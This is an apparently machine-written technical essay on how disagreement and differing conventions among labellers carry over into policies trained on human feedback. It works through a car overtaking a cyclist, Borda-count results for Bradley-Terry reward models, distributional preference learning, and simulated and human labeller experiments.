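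The car's driving then depends on the cut-off. If the engineers allow any overtake with a predicted acceptance of at least 50%, the car passes at 1.0 metre, just as it would if every labeller were lenient. If they require at least 90%, it passes at 1.5 metres.

| Lenient share of labellers | Gap with a cut-off of 0.5 | Gap with a cut-off of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 55% | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
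| 85% | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
| 95% | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |

Replacing two strict labellers with lenient ones in a team of twenty can raise the lenient share from 45% to 55%. With the lower cut-off, this changes the distance of every overtake on a busy road by half a metre. If the team is already 60% lenient, the same replacement does not change the overtaking distance.

The jump is smaller when labellers have different minimum gaps. Suppose five labellers have minimum acceptable gaps of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 metres. With a cut-off of 0.5, the car needs a gap of at least 1.2 metres to pass, which is the middle labeller's minimum. This would not change if the strictest labeller's minimum were 3 metres. With a cut-off of 0.9, all five labellers must accept the gap, so the car needs at least 1.5 metres, the strictest labeller's minimum.

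Low and colleagues' 90% requirement is looser than this because it applies to the average over all drives. If 40% of labellers are strict, a car that passes at 1.0 metre in a quarter of its overtakes and at 1.5 metres in the rest has an average rejection rate of 10%, the most the requirement allows. A policy trained to save time would use the narrow passes where traffic would otherwise make it wait longest.

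Penalties move the switching point again. If the penalty is 20 seconds multiplied by the predicted chance of "unsafe", a pass at 1.0 metre incurs an 8-second penalty and saves only 2 seconds of waiting, so the car keeps to 1.5 metres. It would switch to the narrow pass only if the share of strict labellers fell below 10%. Engineers who set the size of a penalty therefore also set how large a minority must be to affect the driving, probably without meaning to.

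### Comparisons with a third option

Preference comparisons bring in a further complication, because the result can depend on an option that nobody likes best. Suppose the car can pass narrowly, pass widely by crossing the centre line, or wait behind the cyclist. Lenient labellers rank these narrow, wide, wait. Strict labellers rank them wide, wait, narrow, since they would rather wait than pass too close. With 40% strict labellers, and every pair compared equally often, the options win the following shares of their comparisons:

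| Option | Against narrow | Against wide | Against wait | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow pass | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Wide pass | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by these sums, so it puts the wide pass first even though 60% of labellers prefer the narrow one. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for the wide pass, 1.24 for the narrow pass and 0 for waiting. A policy trained to maximise the score will always choose the wide pass, although the narrow pass scores only slightly lower.

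These scores predict that labellers will prefer the wide pass to the narrow one 58% of the time, but the actual figure is 40%. The model gets this pair wrong because one set of scores has to account for all three pairs, and everyone prefers the wide pass to waiting. It predicts the preferred option in 67% of comparisons, while ranking the options narrow, wide, wait would get 73% right. Engineers could spot the problem by checking the predictions for each pair, but an overall accuracy of 67% looks much like the result of ordinary noise.

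If a share s of the labellers is strict, the sums are 2 − 2s for the narrow pass, 1 + s for the wide pass and s for waiting. The car therefore switches from the narrow pass to the wide one once more than a third of the labellers are strict. If the labellers never see the car waiting, the narrow pass wins until half of them are strict.

The mix of recordings also affects which manoeuvre comes first. In an example with twelve clips and again 40% strict labellers, every clip is compared with every other, and clips of the same manoeuvre split their votes evenly. The wide pass comes first if there are four clips of each manoeuvre, but the narrow pass comes first if there are five narrow passes, five wide passes and two clips of waiting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that gives less weight to clips with many near-duplicates,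 though someone still has to decide which clips count as similar.

In this example the third option makes the car more cautious, but a third option can also make it less cautious. Suppose 60% of labellers are strict and the options are to pass at 1.0 metre, at 1.2 metres, or wide over the centre line. Strict labellers rank them wide, 1.2, 1.0. Lenient labellers dislike crossing the line and rank them 1.2, 1.0, wide. The pass at 1.2 metres scores 1.4, the wide pass 1.2 and the pass at 1.0 metre 0.4, so the car passes at 1.2 metres even though most labellers call that distance unsafe.

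### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. Examples include the labeller's identity, facts that only the labeller can see, a different goal given to part of the team, and lapses of judgement. Their central theorem is that, in all these cases, a model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an option wins. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

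The theorem holds because, at the best fit, the model predicts exactly as many wins for each option as the option actually had. Otherwise, raising or lowering the option's score would improve the fit. An option's predicted win rate also rises with its score, so an option that won more must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the first step of this argument to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. The theorem assumes unlimited labels and a model that can give every option any score. The 2023 version also assumes that all pairs are equally likely to come up.

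Real reward models must give similar scores to similar behaviour, which can make them contradict a preference that every labeller shares. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward model that scores behaviour only as a weighted sum of features cannot reproduce the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe cases where every labeller prefers A to B but such a model scores B higher, because other comparisons have more influence on the shared weights. The theorem proves that such cases exist but does not show that they are common.

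Pooling works well when people differ only by chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted model ranks options by their average utility if individual deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Utility here is a number for how good a person considers an option. Labelling conventions break this condition because they produce large differences inside the disputed range and hardly any outside it.

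Even random labelling errors average out only if there are enough labels. In *The Human Factor*, Páez Franco (2024) trained policies for three simulated control tasks on comparisons generated from the true reward, then reversed 25% of the answers at random. In theory this leaves the best ranking unchanged, but the policies did significantly worse in five of the six combinations of task and method for choosing clips. Because the reversals don't follow any labeller's rule, this result shows the effect of noise with limited data, although the thesis describes them as conflicting feedback from different people.

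Comparisons also don't record how strongly labellers prefer one option over another. Suppose a lenient labeller loses 1 unit of utility when the car passes widely instead of narrowly, and a strict one gains 3. If 40% of labellers are strict, the wide pass is better by 0.6 units on average. If the strict labellers gain only 1 unit, the narrow pass is better by 0.2, but the labels are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

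In one example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value the first option at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For the second option, 90% value it at 3 and the rest at 1. Everyone values the third at 2. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2, and 60% of people prefer the first option to each of the others. Preference learning nevertheless ranks the second option highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving less weight to extreme values can neglect a minority with a serious need, but can also limit the influence of people with extreme views.

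A Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport. In the example with 40% strict labellers, if just over a third of the lenient ones claimed to prefer waiting to the wide pass, the sum for the wide pass would fall below 1.2 and the narrow pass would win. Paid labellers may have neither the motive nor the knowledge to do this, but a vehicle owner who rates the car's driving might have both. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions one defence, which takes a median of several fitted models instead of pooling all the labels.

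### Learning a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, trains the model to give each option a range of possible scores instead of one. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the scaled difference into a probability. A second version learns how likely each of ten evenly spaced scores is. In both, a wide spread is meant to reflect hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it should remain however many labels the engineers collect.

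They first tested the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden variable makes the utility either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Every option's average utility therefore equals its number, but ordinary preference learning produced scores that followed the Borda count instead. The Borda formula gives options 0.9 and 0.4 the same score. The distributional model gave a wide spread of scores to each option from 0.8 upwards, where the hidden variable affects utility.

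The second test used chatbot conversations. Some labels marked which of two replies was more helpful and others marked which was less harmful, but the training data did not show which question each label answered. The researchers then measured how often each model rated a harmful reply above a safe one on prompts designed to trick the chatbot.

| Model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
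|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-level distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-level distribution, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the value that the true score has only a 1% chance of falling below, according to the model. The improvement came from using this score, since the average of the learned distribution did worse than the ordinary model. The normal-distribution version showed the same pattern, with 30.5% for the average score and 20.3% for the cautious one.

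The method also calculates the share of variation in a dataset's scores that the visible features explain. In the normal-distribution version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. An engineer with anonymous labels could treat a low share as a warning that the labellers had followed different rules.

The researchers had to strengthen the hidden context to get a clear test. In the original data, harmful prompts mostly came with harmlessness labels, so a model could guess from the prompt which criterion the labeller had used. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original labellers, it agreed with them only 63% of the time. A model trained on driving data could also guess which rule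 the labellers had used. If the strict labellers judge only clips from one city, the model may learn to recognise that city's streets and apply the strict rule there.

For the cyclist, the narrow pass would get a wide spread of scores because some labellers rank it first and others rank it last. A cautious score would therefore favour the wide pass. In an idealised model that captures every labeller's view, a 1% cut-off would let slightly more than 1% of labellers rule out a manoeuvre. The method shows that labels conflict, but engineers still have to decide how much weight to give an objection. The spread also doesn't show whether labellers disagree with each other or each waver between answers.

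### Arguments for and against pooling

Two arguments for pooling are that it gives each label the same weight, so a larger group has more influence, and that it tends to favour compromises. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as an option that no group strongly objects to. The wide pass fits this description, since lenient labellers put it second. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes to argue against the Borda count. In its example, three of five people like blue best, but red wins by 7 points to 6, which the paper presents as counterintuitive. This objection is weaker for manoeuvres near a cyclist, where there is a good case for choosing what everyone can accept. But the 1.2-metre overtake described above was also a compromise, and 60% of labellers thought it unsafe.

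Engineers who want the majority's favourite can take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the model then ranks options by how many of these pairwise votes they win, known as the Copeland rule. With 40% strict labellers, the narrow pass wins two votes, the wide pass one and waiting none, so the car takes the narrow pass. The same labels can therefore lead to different driving, depending on whether engineers take the votes before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent language-model projects already reduce labels to majority votes.

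Xiao and colleagues also defend ordinary training when each pair has only one label, because the model then ranks an option first if it beats all the others in the recorded labels. But the recorded "majority" for each pair is then one person's choice. If the three pairs in the example go to labellers chosen independently, the narrow pass wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and the wide pass wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, each option wins once and the model scores them equally. A driving dataset also contains thousands of similar overtakes, and a model that generalises across them pools their labels again.

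A more basic objection is that a pooled model serves a "mythical" user, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) put it in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They calculate how badly real users can do as a result. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the trained policy delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β describes how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

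If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. At β = 5 this limit is about 2.5, so users may get only 40% of the average utility they could have had. For large β, the worst-case distortion of standard reward-model training is at least about β, twice the limit. Nash learning reaches the limit by looking for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, instead of using a single score. In the cyclist example it picks the narrow pass, because 60% of labellers prefer that to each alternative. A better worst-case guarantee for average utility therefore doesn't protect the stricter minority in a particular case.

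Gölz and colleagues find much larger losses when training also keeps the policy close to an earlier one, as driving programmes that start from imitation may do. The distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with β. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues) traces this growth to a mismatch between the behaviour that people compare and the earlier policy's behaviour. If there is no mismatch and extreme rewards are limited, standard training comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. This is a reason to collect comparisons on a car's own recent driving instead of on old recordings of other drivers.

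*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a policy that always makes the same choice cannot express a lack of consensus. It proposes keeping the disagreement in the policy by weighting each group's preferences in proportion to the group's size. That may suit a chatbot that can offer varied answers. But a car that passed cyclists narrowly in 60% of overtakes and widely in the other 40% would be harder for them to predict, and would still break the strict labellers' rule most of the time.

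Collecting slightly more data from each labeller may help more than changing the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that with one comparison per person, it is impossible to tell a group in which nobody cares from one split evenly between strong opposing views, but two per person can be enough under mild conditions. This works only if the dataset records which answers came from the same person. Models that represent labellers separately also need that record.

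All these methods reflect only the preferences of the people who provide labels. The 40% strict share in the example depends on whom the company hired, and another recruitment drive could easily produce 20% or 70%. Giving more weight to views that more people hold is a good reason for pooling when the labellers represent the people affected. If most labellers drive and few cycle, a vehicle's behaviour can have high average utility for the labellers even though the cyclists being overtaken would choose differently.

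## Experiments with simulated labellers

When a company replaces its human labellers, the new team may differ in skill and attention as well as in labelling convention, so it is hard to tell which difference changed the driving. In a simulation, researchers can change the convention alone. They choose a hidden cost function and a limit, and a script accepts or rejects each recorded trajectory by comparing its total cost with the limit. Raising the limit makes the simulated labeller more lenient.

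Low and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind to check that their learning method, TraCeS, still worked when the labeller's limit changed. Their results can also be used to measure how closely the trained behaviour follows the labeller.

### From accept/reject labels to a cost for each step

The simulated robots include Ant, which has four legs, and Hopper, which has one. Both earn reward for moving quickly to the right, subject to a speed limit. In two other tasks, AntRun and CarRun, a robot travels along an avenue between safety boundaries. In the main experiments, the script accepts a trajectory if the robot breaks the task's safety rule in at most 25 steps. The learning algorithm receives neither the 25-step limit nor a record of which steps break the rule.

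The script labels the trajectory so far at regular checkpoints. These come every 20 steps for Ant and Hopper, whose trajectories last up to 1,000 steps, and every 5 steps for AntRun and CarRun, whose trajectories last 200. Once the total cost has passed the limit, all later labels are "unacceptable", because nothing the robot does can reduce the total.

To find out which steps led to a rejection, TraCeS uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward as it reads. The network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors so far is the predicted chance that the labeller still accepts the trajectory, and training adjusts the factors until these products fit the labels. A logarithm then turns the product into a sum of costs:

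learned cost of a step = −ln(factor)

predicted chance of acceptance = exp(−total learned cost)

Suppose three steps have factors of 1, 0.98 and 0.5. Their learned costs are 0, 0.02 and 0.69, which add up to 0.71, and exp(−0.71) is 0.49. The third step accounts for nearly all of the predicted risk.

Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, had already used a sum of this kind. In their version too, one very low factor makes a whole trajectory unacceptable, however good the rest is. They also found that a policy could not fully follow a rule about past behaviour unless it received the network's summary of earlier steps. A limit on total cost is such a rule, because whether the robot may break the speed limit at a given step depends on how often it has already done so.

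An existing algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, then trains the policy to earn reward while keeping its average learned cost below −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. It raises a penalty on cost while the policy exceeds this limit and lowers the penalty otherwise. The limit comes from the requirement that at least 90% of trajectories be acceptable, but is stricter than that requirement. For example, if nine trajectories in ten have a 99% predicted chance of acceptance and the tenth has a 10% chance, the average chance is 90.1%, which meets the requirement, but the average learned cost is 0.24, more than twice the limit.

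With the labeller's limit at 25, the method produced policies with an average true cost below 25 on all 12 tasks in the main experiments. The averages ranged from 11.3 to 24.7.

### Doubling the labeller's limit

Low and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with a script that accepts trajectories with a total cost of up to 50. This script can represent a lenient labeller, and the script with a limit of 25 can represent a strict one. The ambiguous cases are then the trajectories with a total cost above 25 but no higher than 50. The costs and rewards below are averages over eight training runs.

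| Task | True cost, limit 25 | True cost, limit 50 | Reward, limit 25 | Reward, limit 50 | Labelled trajectories, limit 25 | Labelled trajectories, limit 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.5 | 38.9 | 2,885.4 | 2,523.8 | 4,657 | 5,000 |
| Hopper | 17.1 | 47.9 | 1,610.7 | 1,372.9 | 2,993 | 5,000 |
| AntRun | 21.4 | 43.9 | 590.5 | 511.5 | 6,521 | 5,000 |
| CarRun | 23.3 | 49.9 | 568.3 | 641.4 | 8,832 | 5,000 |

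When the labeller's limit rose by 25, the true cost rose by an average of 24.8. This is close to the one-to-one shift in the cyclist example, where moving the labeller's line by half a metre moves the car by half a metre. In CarRun, the robot broke the safety rule in about 12% of its steps under the strict labeller and 25% under the lenient one. Every policy trained with the lenient labeller had an average cost well above what the strict labeller accepts.

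The number of labelled trajectories also changed, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the limit. But that number rose for Ant and Hopper and fell for AntRun and CarRun, while the cost rose on all four tasks. Low and colleagues also ran many variants with the limit at 25. They cut the labels to 1,000 trajectories, started with an untrained network, chose the trajectories to label at random, or spaced the checkpoints further apart. In some runs they gave only one label at the end of each trajectory. Across the variants with correct labels and the same 90% requirement, the average cost ranged from 14.0 to 20.1 on Ant, 17.1 to 31.1 on Hopper, 21.4 to 26.6 on AntRun and 6.2 to 25.0 on CarRun. None of these figures is close to the corresponding cost with a limit of 50, so the difference in the number of labels is very unlikely to explain the rise in cost.

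Low and colleagues conclude that their method "remains effective when the underlying acceptance boundary changes". This is a fair reading, because each policy's average cost stayed within its own labeller's limit. In the same results, however, the labeller's rule determined how often the robots broke the speed limit or strayed outside the boundaries. A method that reliably satisfies any labeller will therefore produce different behaviour when labellers differ.

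More surprisingly, reward fell by 12% to 15% on three tasks with the lenient labeller and rose only on CarRun, by 13%. Every policy that the strict labeller accepts is also acceptable to the lenient one, so a higher limit cannot reduce the best reward available. The falls must therefore come from imperfect training. PPO-Lagrangian with direct access to the true cost also gained little or no reward from the higher limit on Ant (−2%), AntRun (2%) and CarRun (4%). Its reward rose by 32% on Hopper, but results there varied widely between runs.

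The robots therefore used the extra tolerance even where it brought little or no benefit. This is probably because PPO-Lagrangian penalises cost only as much as needed to keep the policy within the allowance, so training does little to make an already acceptable policy safer. In the cyclist example, the car passes at the limit because a narrower gap saves time. The robot experiments suggest that a labeller's limit can determine behaviour even without such an incentive.

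The effect of the labeller's limit also depends on the learning algorithm. Low and colleagues tested a simpler method that estimates the costs and the limit separately. When the limit doubled, the true cost of its policies rose on all four tasks, by between 23 and 124. Another method, RLSF, is given the limit but learns the costs from labels. On Ant, its policies had an average cost of 5.8 with a limit of 25 and 4.4 with a limit of 50, so the more lenient limit did not raise the cost. RLSF's caution reduced its reward, which was lower than that of TraCeS with both limits. RLSF also used far fewer labelled trajectories with the higher limit, which makes its two results harder to compare.

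Engineers can loosen the rule themselves by lowering the required share of acceptable trajectories. With a strict labeller and 1,000 labelled trajectories, lowering this requirement from 90% to 50% raised the true cost by 11.0 on Ant, 31.1 on Hopper, 7.5 on AntRun and 19.6 on CarRun. The average increase was 17.3, compared with 24.8 from doubling the labeller's limit. Changing the requirement between 99% and 80% made much less difference. For a design team, writing clear labelling guidelines would therefore matter more than choosing between 90% and 95%.

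### Random errors in the same experiments

Low and colleagues also tested how random label errors affect the policies. They kept the limit at 25, used 1,000 labelled trajectories per run, and gave each checkpoint label a fixed chance of being wrong. The table gives the average true cost.

| Task | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
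| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

A full-length Ant or Hopper trajectory has 50 checkpoint labels. At an error rate of 5%, an average of 2.5 of them are wrong, and about 92% of such trajectories contain at least one error. Even so, the cost on three of the four tasks stayed below the limit at error rates of 5% and 10%. At 20%, it went only slightly above the limit on two of those three.

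Hopper is the exception, with an average cost of 33.9 when 5% of labels were wrong, which is 36% above the limit, and 49.0 when 20% were wrong. The paper's summary that cost stays "near or below" the limit at error rates of up to 10% therefore describes Hopper too favourably. However, the excess at 5% could be chance, because individual runs varied widely (the average has a standard error of about 7) and the average cost was lower at 10% than at 5%.

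Random errors at 20% raised Hopper's cost about as much as the lenient labeller did, but the results varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 55.2 compared with 12.4 for the lenient labeller. Some runs with random errors must have gone far above the limit while others stayed well below it. The lenient labeller's change of convention shifted the cost more predictably, with every label correct by that labeller's own rule.

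Random errors at the checkpoints also create patterns that no consistent labeller would produce, such as "unacceptable" at step 200 and "acceptable" at step 220. TraCeS cannot fit these patterns exactly, because its predicted chance of acceptance never rises during a trajectory. A lenient labeller's answers still change only once, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", but later than a strict labeller's. The network can fit those answers exactly, so the quality of the fit would not reveal that anyone might object to them.

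Labelling errors mainly made the policies for AntRun and CarRun more cautious. With 10% of labels wrong, the true cost fell on both tasks, and reward fell by 26% on AntRun and 6% on CarRun. This agrees with the earlier calculation for a 90% requirement. Low and colleagues give a related explanation, that errors make the predicted chances of acceptance vary more between trajectories, which widens the gap between the 90% requirement and the stricter allowance the policy must meet. With 20% of labels wrong, however, both tasks had higher costs than with no errors, so labelling errors do not reliably make a policy safer.

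The two experiments are not an exact comparison of random errors with conventions. The lenient labeller judged 5,000 trajectories per run, and more labels would probably have helped the network average out random errors. A better test would change the same number of labels at random in one case and by moving the limit in the other.

### How close good behaviour lies to the limit

Conventions should matter most on tasks where good behaviour lies close to the safety boundary. Low and colleagues tested the effect of fewer labels per trajectory by increasing the distance between checkpoints from 20 steps to 40. The reward for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, fell from 1,656.9 to 1,398.2 and its cost rose from 22.6 to 29.6, while Ant's reward rose and its cost fell. They suggest that good Walker2d behaviour often lies close to the safety boundary, where small errors about which steps led to a rejection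 can noticeably change the policy, and that Ant may have more room for error.

Other results in the paper cast doubt on this explanation. RLSF's policies for Walker2d earned a reward of 2,797.7 at an average cost of 0.3, while TraCeS's policies earned 2,211.2 at a cost of 24.1. This robot can therefore perform well while staying far from the limit, even though TraCeS did not find such a policy. But RLSF was given the limit and used nearly three times as many labelled trajectories.

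HalfCheetah, another running robot, shows the same pattern. PPO-Lagrangian with access to the true cost had a reward of 3,008.3 and a cost of 2.1, while TraCeS had a reward of 2,372.5 and a cost of 22.4. The theory of slack assumes that training finds the best acceptable behaviour. If training finds only a mediocre policy near the limit, the labeller's convention can matter even though a better policy would satisfy both strict and lenient labellers.

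The tests with random errors and with a limit of 50 did not include Walker2d or HalfCheetah. It would be useful to know whether doubling the limit also doubles the cost in these two tasks. If it does, the amount of slack in a task would be a poor guide to how much its labellers matter, at least with this training method.

### Scripted labellers for preference comparisons

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built the *B-Pref* benchmark to test algorithms quickly without hiring people. Researchers who study preference comparisons often use its scripts as simulated labellers. The benchmark has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, each with a hidden reward. An "oracle" script always picks the clip with the higher total reward. Lee and colleagues considered a labeller who never errs unrealistic, so each of the other scripts changes one part of this rule.

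| Script | How it answers | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Records a tie if the clips' rewards are close | A convention for ambiguous pairs |
| Skip | Discards the pair if both clips are poor | A convention for poor clips, whether or not they are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip | A convention for judging all pairs |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of answers | Random label error |
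| Stochastic | Chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula | Random variation, greatest on close pairs |

Only the equal script has a rule specifically for ambiguous pairs. It records a tie when the difference in reward is less than a tenth of the current policy's average reward for a clip of that length. If the policy averages 30 per clip, any difference below 3 counts as a tie. When the average rises to 45, the cut-off rises to 4.5, so a pair that differs by 4 changes from a preference to a tie. The range of differences that count as ties therefore grows as the policy improves, although the labeller's rule stays the same.

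The myopic script weights each step 10% less than the next, so the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight. The script can reverse the oracle's answer when one clip starts well and the other ends well. In driving, a comparable labeller might forgive a close pass because the car returned smoothly to its lane.

In the first experiments, Lee and colleagues found that both learning algorithms they tested often performed poorly with the mistake and stochastic scripts. On harder tasks such as Quadruped, where a four-legged robot learns to walk, the equal and skip scripts gave better results than the oracle. Softening every label slightly in the training formula, to allow for random mistakes, barely helped in a test on Walker, a simpler walking task.

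These scripts are still in use. *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for noisy preferences, reuses the oracle, equal and mistake scripts, with the same setting for ties. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) use all six scripts in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* to test a reward model that also learns to predict what happens next. As a baseline, they report detailed results for PEBBLE, an algorithm from the 2021 benchmark.

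The next table gives PEBBLE's scores with the largest number of labels tested on each task. A score of 1 means the policy did as well over the course of training as one trained directly on the hidden reward.

| Task and number of labels | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Mistake | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Cheetah, 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
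| Quadruped, 2,000 | 0.94 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Button press, 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Sweep into, 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, so the pattern across all 24 combinations of task and number of labels is more informative. The Equal labeller beat the oracle in 21 combinations, tied in two and lost in one. Skip did better than the oracle in 17 and worse in six. Myopic did better in 11 and worse in 11, and Mistake did worse in 19.

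A tie probably helps because it describes a close pair more accurately. If the oracle has to choose between clips with rewards of 30 and 31, its answer looks as definite as a choice between 10 and 50, and the reward model learns to separate the two clips' scores, whereas a tie trains it to give them similar scores. This supports giving labellers a "can't decide" option, although it does not show what happens when one labeller uses that option and another never does.

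The skip results are harder to interpret because descriptions of the script differ. Lee and colleagues discard a pair when both clips are poor, whereas Metcalf and colleagues describe the script as discarding 10% of pairs at random. Under the second description, the script only makes the dataset slightly smaller and does not represent a labelling convention. Both scripts affected performance far less than the mistake script.

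Random errors did more harm than conventions in these experiments, which seems to contradict the theory. The errors did more harm partly because the number of labels was limited and the mistake script reversed clear-cut comparisons as often as close ones. More importantly, none of the scripts consistently favours caution or speed. The equal script records no preference between close clips, so it doesn't push the policy in either direction. A labeller who always preferred the slower overtake in doubtful cases would push it towards caution.

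The scores also measure performance only by the oracle's standard. Two walking robots can earn the same hidden reward with different gaits, one of which may look better at the end of a short clip. A myopic labeller could therefore change how a robot moves without changing its score. The TraCeS experiments were better suited to detecting a change of convention because they measured the same cost that the labeller's limit applied to. A study of overtaking would likewise need to record the side gap as well as an overall driving score.

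Ambiguous pairs can become more common in the training data when an algorithm chooses which pairs to label. Lee and colleagues compared several selection methods on Quadruped, using the equal script and 2,000 labels. Choosing the pairs the reward model was least certain about produced more ties than choosing at random, but also better policies. If the same happens with driving systems, a labeller may see borderline overtakes much more often than they occur in ordinary traffic, and the labelling convention will determine a larger share of the labels.

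### What simulated labellers leave out

The size of the effect in these experiments depends on how far the researchers moved the limit. Low and colleagues chose 25 and 50 to test their method, and neither number describes a real labeller. The result suggests that a difference between labellers carries over to the policy almost in full, but engineers cannot learn from a simulation how large that difference is in their own team or whether scripted labels resemble human ones.

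Each policy in the comparison learned from one perfectly consistent labeller. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reasonably stable labelling rule and might need recalibration if a labeller's tolerance drifts. They did not mix strict and lenient labels in one dataset, so the experiment does not test the predictions about pooled labels.

The scripts also apply the same limit in every situation, whereas human labellers may be strict in rain and lenient on an empty road. A single limit per labeller cannot represent two people who agree about one of these situations and disagree about the other. Researchers could write more complicated scripts, but they would have to decide in advance what people disagree about.

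In one small test by Low and colleagues, a human labeller watched recordings of the HalfCheetah robot and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled trajectories in each of three training runs, policies trained with TraCeS stayed upright in 66.7% of the evaluation trajectories, compared with 50.0% for RLSF and 33.3% for the simpler method. However, a fall is usually obvious, so the labeller had to judge few of the borderline cases on which careful people disagree.

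## Experiments with human labellers

People who compare clips may not be able to state the rule they follow, and may change it from one pair to the next. Researchers therefore can't change that rule by a known amount, as they can with a script. Most instead train one policy on people's labels and another on labels from a script that always prefers the clip with the higher hidden score, then compare the two policies by that score.

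### Contractors and a driving game

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared people's labels with scripted labels for training policies in simulated robot tasks and Atari games. On most of the games, policies trained on people's labels did as well as, or slightly worse than, those trained on the same number of scripted labels, and often about as well as those trained on 40% fewer scripted labels. They offered three possible reasons for the shortfall: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same training run, and an uneven pace of labelling, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow range of situations. They did not test the three separately, so their results don't show how much the differences between contractors mattered.

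In Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to pass other cars, a policy trained on the contractors' labels played better than one trained on the real score. A car that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so a script that compares clips by score often records a tie. The contractors tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards passing another, so their labels rewarded partial success. Human labels also helped with a simulated four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

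These conventions helped because they favoured behaviour that also raised the score. In a separate experiment with the same game, Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to train an Enduro car to keep level with the traffic instead of passing it. The labellers' rule clearly determined how the car drove, but this was a deliberate change of goal, not a difference over borderline cases.

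In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined up to 6,800 comparisons per game with recordings of a human expert playing. In the driving game Enduro, where human judgements had helped, the recordings made the policy worse because the expert played relatively poorly. The researchers also estimated that human labellers made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time, which mattered little in most games but did harm in one.

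### Similar scores from different labels

The largest comparison of human and scripted labels is *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple (2024). They recruited 2,033 crowd workers from 46 countries to compare pairs of clips of a simulated two-legged robot learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair, giving about 280,000 judgements. Workers could choose either clip, call the two equal or answer "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label. Each policy learned from 1,000 labelled pairs, collected in ten rounds.

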